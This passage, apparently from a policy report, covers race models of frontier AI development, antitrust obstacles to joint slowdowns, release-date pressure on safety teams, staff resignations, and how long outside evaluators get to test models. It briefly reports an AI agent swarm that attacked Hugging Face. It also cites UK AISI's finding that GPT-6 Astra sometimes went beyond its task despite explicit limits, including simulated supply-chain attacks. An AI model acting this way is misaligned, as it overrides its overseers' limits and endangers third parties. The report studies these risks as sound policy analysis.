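Fudenberg and Koh also consider capabilities that stay secret until a firm deploys them. The longer a capability stays secret, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can react, so cheating on a slowdown becomes more attractive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information about rivals is dangerous because teams choose only once and can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond to each other have less reason to break away from a slowdown, because each knows its rival would notice and speed up. Frontier companies release models several times a year, so their situation is closer to the one Fudenberg and Koh model.

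Recent events do not fit Fudenberg and Koh's assumption, in the secrecy case, that hidden capabilities create no risk before deployment. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the gap between racing and coordination. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three.

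Each lab slows down until one more month of delay no longer removes enough danger to be worth it. Gan calls the required reduction in danger a hurdle. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the hurdle is only the cost of receiving profits later, r, which he sets at 0.25% a month. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the hurdle to 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points. In symbols, a racing lab's hurdle is

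N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it comes to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
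| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's inputs are illustrative. He takes the 18 months and the 75% risk at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing labs spend exactly half of their computing power on capabilities. The 18 months is therefore an assumption, and only the 69 months is a result of the model. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. If the risk at full speed is below roughly 12%, no value of κ makes the labs race as fast as he assumes.

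Gan also tests what happens when one lab adopts the slow pace of the common rule by itself. Its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. The rivals slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect, but not by much. Gan finds that they can even speed up slightly if the prize is small compared with what every lab stands to keep.

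### Whether the models fit cybersecurity

All these models assume that a disaster hurts every company. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues set every firm's payoff after a disaster to zero, so it hurts them all equally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and in Gan's, it wipes out every lab. An ordinary breach does not hurt the whole industry in this way. The attack on Hugging Face left OpenAI in business and did not affect its competitors.

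This makes the models too optimistic about cybersecurity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when a disaster would cost the winner its whole prize. If a disaster would cost the winner only half of its prize, because outsiders bear the rest, each team gains at least twice as much as it loses by giving up a little safety, however unsafe it already is, so both teams end up taking no precautions.

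The same thing happens to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. If each year brings a 30% chance of a breach that permanently costs both firms 1% of their profits, they treat it like a 0.3% annual chance of ruin. That is far below the 4% at which pacing would become worthwhile in the example above. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses, which liability is meant to make them do.

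Liability has another advantage that the race models leave out. In the earlier example of companies A and B, if only the company whose model the attackers used has to pay the $100 million, each company expects to pay $50 million when both launch early.

| $100 million falls on the company responsible | B finishes its tests | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its tests | 0, 0 | −40, −60 |
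| A launches early | −60, −40 | −50, −50 |

Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. This is true even though two companies that both launch early pay only $100 million between them, compared with $200 million in the assurance problem. A company can avoid this cost by testing, which would not protect it from a loss of trust in the whole industry caused by its rival. This only works if victims can tell whose model the attackers used.

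The race models can also apply to cyberattacks, if the attacks are large enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. During such an attack, neither Anthropic nor its rivals could sell their models. Companies therefore face something closer to an assurance problem over an attack on that scale, rather than the near prisoner's dilemma they face over ordinary breaches.

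A short delay may also do a lab less harm than the models suggest. Most of them describe a single race with one winner, whereas customers of today's AI companies can switch back when the next AI model comes out. Gan allows for this. With his numbers, arriving one month after two equal rivals lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33.3% to 31.7%. But if the prize were worth $1 trillion, that month would still reduce the lab's expected winnings by more than $16 billion, so even a few weeks of testing can look expensive to a lab that believes the prize is enormous.

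Rivalry may help prevent accidents that customers notice. Trout expects fierce competition to make companies spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, because a safer product is hard to separate from a better one. For example, a company loses sales if its agent deletes users' files. But he thinks companies neglect rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

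### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can be made to work for safety in general, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how this "race to the top" works. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, and people who care about it apply for jobs there. When they accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

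Recruits and customers reward either company, A or B, if it tests properly. In the original prisoner's dilemma, with a shared cost of $10 million, a reward worth more than $40 million would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, so a reward of that size is not absurd.

Some recent events fit this account. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them of its competitors. Two months later OpenAI named four embedded evaluators. But by then OpenAI had also been through the Hugging Face breach and its first lawsuits, and either would have given it a reason to invite outsiders in. The main evidence that recruits change other companies' behaviour is Amodei's own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier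 models.

The race models suggest two objections. The first, which Amodei concedes, is that the method works best for the leading company, and a safety-minded company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up increases the danger to every lab, even if its rivals do not respond. The second is that recruits and customers can tell whether a company has outside evaluators, but hardly whether those evaluators had one week or six, or whether the test system was properly sealed. A company that competes for their approval will therefore improve the visible practices first.

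Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and no longer relies only on setting a good example. He called for coordination between companies in September and for legislation in November.

### Attempts at joint restraint

On 28 July 2026, before their companies had acted, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. The number passed 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request is sensible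 if they think they face an assurance problem, because a company will hold back more readily if it can check that the others are doing so.

Amodei's September essay went further. By "pacing" he does not mean that companies should stop training models, but that they should take the time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can verify that it keeps its commitments.
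2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. But a company can easily voice support without slowing down itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company can sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to start one.

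On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The document is one page long. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas that include cybersecurity
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
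- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord has no penalties, does not limit how fast companies develop models, and does not require them to publish the audits. It leaves open whether to turn the four layers into law later. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

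Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. But its audits could make the labs devote more of their computing power to safety. Gan estimates that if every lab raised that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not offset part of the added safety by racing faster.

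The accord may be more useful for cybersecurity than that estimate implies. Many of the failures of 2026 came from badly isolated test systems and warnings that nobody acted on, and auditors can find such faults without slowing any company down. Gan's model does not cover how well auditors find them. If companies later agree to wait for one another, regular audits would also give them some of the assurance they need, provided each can learn what the others' auditors found.

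### Why competition law may forbid a slowdown

An agreement between AI companies to slow down faces an antitrust obstacle that an agreement on audits mostly avoids. American law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and courts usually don't weigh the benefits of an agreement to fix prices or limit output before condemning it. If the leading AI companies agreed to release no new model for six months, customers would have fewer and older products to choose from, which looks much like a limit on output.

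An agreement between AI companies to delay releases may violate antitrust law even if the motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and left that question to Congress. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said they had agreed to wait because rivalry makes them careless.

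Common safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, meaning that a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared method for testing whether a model can break into a network could be lawful under that rule, though a shared release calendar might not be. Gan notes that even the accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promise to "meet regularly to establish standards".

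Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Anyone who sued the companies over a slowdown would have to show that they had agreed to it, since a company may lawfully decide by itself to slow down and say so in public. But even a weak case could discourage cooperation if company lawyers responded by advising executives not to discuss testing times with rivals.

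The law thus protects the people who buy AI models, but many of the people an insecure model endangers are not buyers. If a better chatbot is released six months late, its subscribers can point to a loss, while a hospital that escaped an attack because of the delay will never know that it did.

### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from these rules that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The government has been suspicious of the request.

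"Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep competitors out. A slowdown could do this if it stopped smaller companies from catching up, or if it imposed tests that only the largest could afford. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July statement, rejects the suggestion of hidden motives and writes that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. The employees may well be sincere, but a sincere proposal can still protect their employers from competition.

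Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for common rules even if they had neither public spirit nor a wish for a monopoly. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors.

The race models lend some support to the critics. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can improve welfare in some circumstances, and in Gan's model, labs race less when there are two of them than when there are three. On this reasoning, the market concentration that antitrust law exists to prevent would make AI safer. A government that accepted it would have to weigh higher prices and fewer choices against a safety benefit that depends on how dangerous the race is.

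The effect of a slowdown also depends on which companies have to slow down. Under Gan's common rule, every lab slows down equally, so the ranking and the leader's lead stay the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms pace themselves, the leader holds back while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. A rule that worked this way would restrain only the companies with the most capable models, and they would lose their lead.

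## Product teams, safety teams and the release date

The race models treat each company as a single decision-maker. In a real company, shareholders own the business, executives set the launch date, product teams prepare the launch and safety teams test the model. Each group gains or loses different things by waiting, so a company can release a model earlier than even its owners want.

### Why a manager may launch when the company should wait

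Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a board, relies on an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. (The agent here is a person, not an AI agent.)

When the invented company described earlier bears half of the damage from an attack, its shareholders gain by waiting four weeks, but the manager who picks the date may not. In this example, she would lose a $400,000 bonus by missing the date, while an attack would cost her $3 million in pay and shares. Waiting lowers the chance of an attack from 10% to 4%, which saves her an expected $180,000, less than the bonus, so she launches on time. The board could change her mind by raising her loss from an attack above about $6.7 million or by no longer tying her bonus to the date.

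The board will also struggle to tell whether a delay was worthwhile. If the company delayed 100 such launches, it would lose $40 million each time. On average, 90 would have gone well without the delay, 6 would avoid an attack because of it, and 4 would end in an attack anyway. The board would see 96 launches without an attack and could not tell which 6 the delay had protected. A successful launch, by contrast, brings in customers within days, and everyone knows who ran it.

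Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong rewards for a measurable task draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. One remedy they discuss is to give the two tasks to different people. AI companies do something like this when they set up separate safety teams, but the product and safety teams then have to agree on a release date.

### What a fixed date does to a veto

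Suppose executives announce a launch for the 30th, the model comes out of training on the 16th, and a full test takes four weeks. On the 30th, the safety team has half its results, none of them alarming. It cannot show that the model is either dangerous or safe, so all it can honestly do is ask for more time. The people it has to ask have already promised the model to customers. Whether the launch goes ahead depends on what kind of power the team has over the release.

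| The team's power | What happens on launch day if the tests are unfinished | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It advises | The launch goes ahead unless executives take the advice | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| It must sign off | The launch waits for the signature | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who judges the company's risk assessment jointly with the chief executive |
| It can block | The launch goes ahead unless the team stops it | The safety committee of OpenAI's board |

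Requiring safety sign-off before a launch gives the best protection against testing being cut short, because the launch has to wait until the tests are finished. A team that can only block a launch has to do so on incomplete evidence, and it takes the blame for the lost revenue if the finished tests find nothing. But a sign-off rule gives little protection if executives can replace the person who signs, or if that person holds shares that gain value from a quick launch.

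### GPT-4o and the resignations of 2024

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o two months earlier. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

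OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and was "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. This case is firmer evidence than most accounts of release pressure because both sides agree the tests took a week.

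The team had also prepared for the short window by holding dry runs before the model arrived and agreeing a fallback plan with executives. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Executives then had less reason to resist a bad result, because OpenAI could change the model and keep the release date. The plan could not help with problems that the testers had no time to find. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post's account does not show that the short tests let a dangerous model through.

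William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, saying the company had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI had promised Leike's team 20% of its computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never received it. This claim is stronger evidence than a remark about culture because an auditor could check it against the company's records.

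By August, eight more safety researchers had left OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). Their reasons differed. One of them, the co-founder John Schulman, wrote that lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving and that the company's leaders were committed to it.

In May 2025, CNBC reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI were putting products ahead of research. At Meta, for example, the long-standing research lab FAIR had lost priority to the team building generative AI products. A company that moves researchers to product work may still test its products well, so the report is only indirect evidence about safety tests.

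### The "code red" of December 2025

In early December 2025, weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* describes OpenAI as worried about falling ChatGPT traffic and losing users to Google. Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT and postpone other plans, including advertising. Some employees reportedly asked to delay GPT-5.2 so they could improve it. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, The Verge's unnamed sources said that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and moved it forward because of competitors.

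OpenAI released the model on 11 December. An executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Selected customers had already been trying the model for several weeks. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company had declared code reds before to focus staff on one goal.

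The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have finished the model weeks before launch and still have launched it sooner than planned. If The Verge's sources are right, OpenAI brought the release forward because of a rival. It is much less clear whether the safety tests suffered. The employees who wanted more time may have wanted it to work on security, or to improve features such as making spreadsheets. The early customers included a legal start-up and a note-taking app, which are better placed to judge whether a model is useful than whether an attacker could misuse it.

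### Warnings and resignations at OpenAI in 2026

The most direct evidence that a release date affected security is an email exchange at OpenAI that reporters saw, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees wrote to top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures.

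The emails make commercial pressure a more plausible cause of the breach than it first seemed. OpenAI did not plan to release the model that did most of the damage, but deadlines for other models could still have weakened the monitoring of its tests. Better monitoring might not have been enough, however, because staff let the test continue after the alert in June.

OpenAI replied that it takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and has slowed some of its development, according to Yang Liang's Chinese-language DoNews summary (2026) of the Times story. Employees said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most everyday security decisions. As president, Brockman also has to consider the rest of the business, including its launches.

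In Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people say that staff took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some believed that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The day before the story was published, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers, described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

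Before resigning from OpenAI in the autumn, David Robinson helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He mainly criticizes "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that this practice "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

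OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Part of Robinson's dispute with the company is about facts, since OpenAI may sincerely believe that it learns more from a month of real use than from another month of tests. But that belief also supports launching early, and many of the failures harm people outside the company.

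### A chief scientist who wants to slow down

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, and he reports that this method is becoming less reliable. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors or governments could enforce.

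Pachocki thinks the best argument for speed is the need to build defences against other AI systems, but he warns against using it as "an excuse for recklessness". He says OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself because he sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think that greatly accelerating such research is right for the field as a whole. Companies in the race models likewise would prefer a general slowdown but keep going without one. A worried executive may therefore be no more able than a worried tester to delay a launch while rivals continue.

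Altman told staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Critics doubted that the company wanted binding limits. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state bills that would require outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI lobbied against a measure close to one its chief scientist recommends. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

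### Departures from Anthropic

Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious company, but it has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew (2026) quotes him as saying he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". He may have meant pressure to rush a release or something else, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT, which has little to do with security, so a count of departures can easily mislead.

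Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, was more explicit. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He objected to the race itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, but he also wrote that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best".

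### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in public are not a random sample of staff, because satisfied employees seldom explain publicly why they stay. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees think it reckless, and ten of them leave and say so publicly. The public would see the same ten resignations if 500 employees agreed with them. Anonymous sources make it even harder to count the critics, because the five people cited in one story may include the three cited in another.

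Critics also face financial pressure to stay quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, which were often most of their pay. It dropped the practice after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and the agreements became public.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. They had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not said what the material was, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) found no statement from the three. The dismissals may have been justified, since a company has to protect some secrets, but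 they are likely to make other employees more careful about talking to outsiders.

The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how often release dates override safety. Documents are more useful, as are specific facts that both sides accept, and an official inquiry can collect both.

### The inquiry into Microsoft

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, investigated Microsoft after hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, in 2023. Its 2024 report concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

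The hackers had obtained a digital signing key from 2016, which let them forge proof of a user's identity. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. But it had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused a major outage, and had not yet built a system to replace them automatically or an alarm for old keys. This fits the principal-agent account well, because customers notice an outage immediately but nobody notices a theft that a new key has prevented.

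In September 2023 Microsoft publicly described how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for this account, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

The board recommended that Microsoft consider postponing new features until it had substantially improved its security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The board in the invented example could do something similar with its manager's bonus.

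The inquiry examined cloud services rather than AI, and it followed a serious failure, so it cannot show how common such priorities are. But the panel had access to company staff and evidence that journalists rarely get. It relied on Microsoft's cooperation because it could not compel testimony. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the panel's members in January 2025, so the panel could not investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR's inquiry into that attack did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

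Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to fill this gap by reading governance records, interviewing staff and examining how companies make safety decisions. They recommend frequent checks on a company's systems and periodic, deeper reviews of things that change more slowly, such as its safety culture. California's lawsuit might also bring internal emails about the tests into court.

### Boards and trusts

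OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 on terms that let the committee halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. If it has not, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no reason to intervene or was reluctant to do so.

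OpenAI's board used a much stronger power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. According to an Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the directors had found that he "had not been forthcoming" with them about several issues, including a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board protocols. Most employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Even so, the episode showed later directors how risky it is to overrule a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

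OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which gives their directors a legal defence if shareholders complain about a delayed release. This legal form does not require directors to delay, however. The public cannot sue to force a delay either, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balance between profit and public benefit.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more influence, though it acts slowly. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the trust to eventually elect a majority of the board. The trustees could use that power to replace directors who kept approving hasty launches, but probably not in time to affect a launch next week. They have a direct say in a launch only when Anthropic's case for it relies heavily on the risk from rivals. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it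 said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. There is no public record of the trust delaying a model.

### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

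A tester who thinks a week is too short may not qualify for this protection, because she does not yet know whether the model is dangerous. Her case would be stronger if the company had promised longer tests in its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But that requirement also gives companies a reason to keep their promises about testing time vague.

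SB 53's reporting process is also slow compared with a launch. Large developers must offer staff an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an argument over a release date may last only two weeks. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not provide for postponing a release. Its whistleblower protections also do not list journalists or private testing organisations as recipients. An employee who took her doubts to an outside evaluator, as the three dismissed researchers allegedly did, would need protection from other laws.

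## How long testers get before release, and what short tests miss

OpenAI and its critics agree that the main safety tests of GPT-4o took a week. For most launches, outsiders have to infer the timing from remarks in system cards and evaluators' reports. The ideal measure is the testing window, the time from a tester's first access to a model until the last date on which findings can still affect its release. Companies seldom publish that last date, so outsiders usually count the days an external evaluator spent with the model instead.

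### Disclosed testing times

Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model, correcting some entries after spot checks. The list quotes the original documents, which miclchen advises readers to consult. SecureBio, an organisation that tests what models know about dangerous biology, confirms in its own report that it had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The other durations rely on the list's quotations.

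The table has no test durations for the newest models. METR (2026) lists the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI let it use, but not how long it had access to them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give a duration for outside tests either. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, UK AISI and Apollo Research tested Astra. UK AISI found that in a minority of cases the model went beyond its task, even when its instructions explicitly stated the limits. Some of these cases involved simulated attacks through software that other people rely on.

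| Model | Date | External evaluator | Time disclosed | Working days, roughly | Original document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 4 | METR's report |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 9 | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | METR's report |
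| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 or 15 | OpenAI's system card (15 days); METR's report (three weeks) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | A week at most | 5 at most | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | Anthropic's system card |
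| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | SecureBio's report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated | – | METR's report |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Not stated | – | OpenAI's safety overview |

The testing times in the table do not fall steadily. METR had 6 to 12 days with OpenAI's models in September 2024, three weeks in August 2025 and two weeks that November. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models halved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but that compares only two launches. Most other comparisons in the table are between different evaluators looking for different dangers.

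A single figure for a model's testing time can mislead, because different groups may get different amounts of time. OpenAI's outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, began work on early versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch. OpenAI's own staff had one week for a separate set of tests. CAISI had about a week with Opus 4.6, while UK AISI had three days.

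Undisclosed testing windows may be longer or shorter than these. Companies have more reason to advertise a long window than a short one, which suggests that the undisclosed ones are shorter. But evaluators have a reason to mention a short window, because it explains limited results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also lists a biology evaluation by CAISI, but miclchen's list gives no duration for it.

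### What testers told reporters

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave for testing its models, an account retold in TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. Sources said they had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and that some of its worrying abilities came to light only two months into testing. A person testing o3 called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company strikes a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

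The table partly supports this. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, which fits the sources' memory of six months of tests. If they are right, testing time fell sharply before the first row of the table and has fluctuated since. The sources also said that the o3 schedule left testers less than a week, whereas METR had at least 15 days. These accounts can both be true if OpenAI gave some testers the model later than others.

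Six months is a generous baseline, though, because GPT-4's testers had to invent many methods that later testers could reuse. A discovery that took two months in 2022 might take a week now, or it might take longer, because a current model can do far more and testers have to check all of it.

In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the models, but three working days with Opus 4.6 and eight days with GPT-5.5 fit the description. Testers also said they often share a single connection to the model with other organisations, and that the company caps their use. They then reach the cap before they finish, no matter how many days they have.

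Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes short testing windows and limited access to testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill. An evaluator who publicly complains about getting three days may get none next time. Public complaints therefore probably understate the problem, though the testers who do speak to reporters may have had the worst experiences.

### The norm of 20 working days

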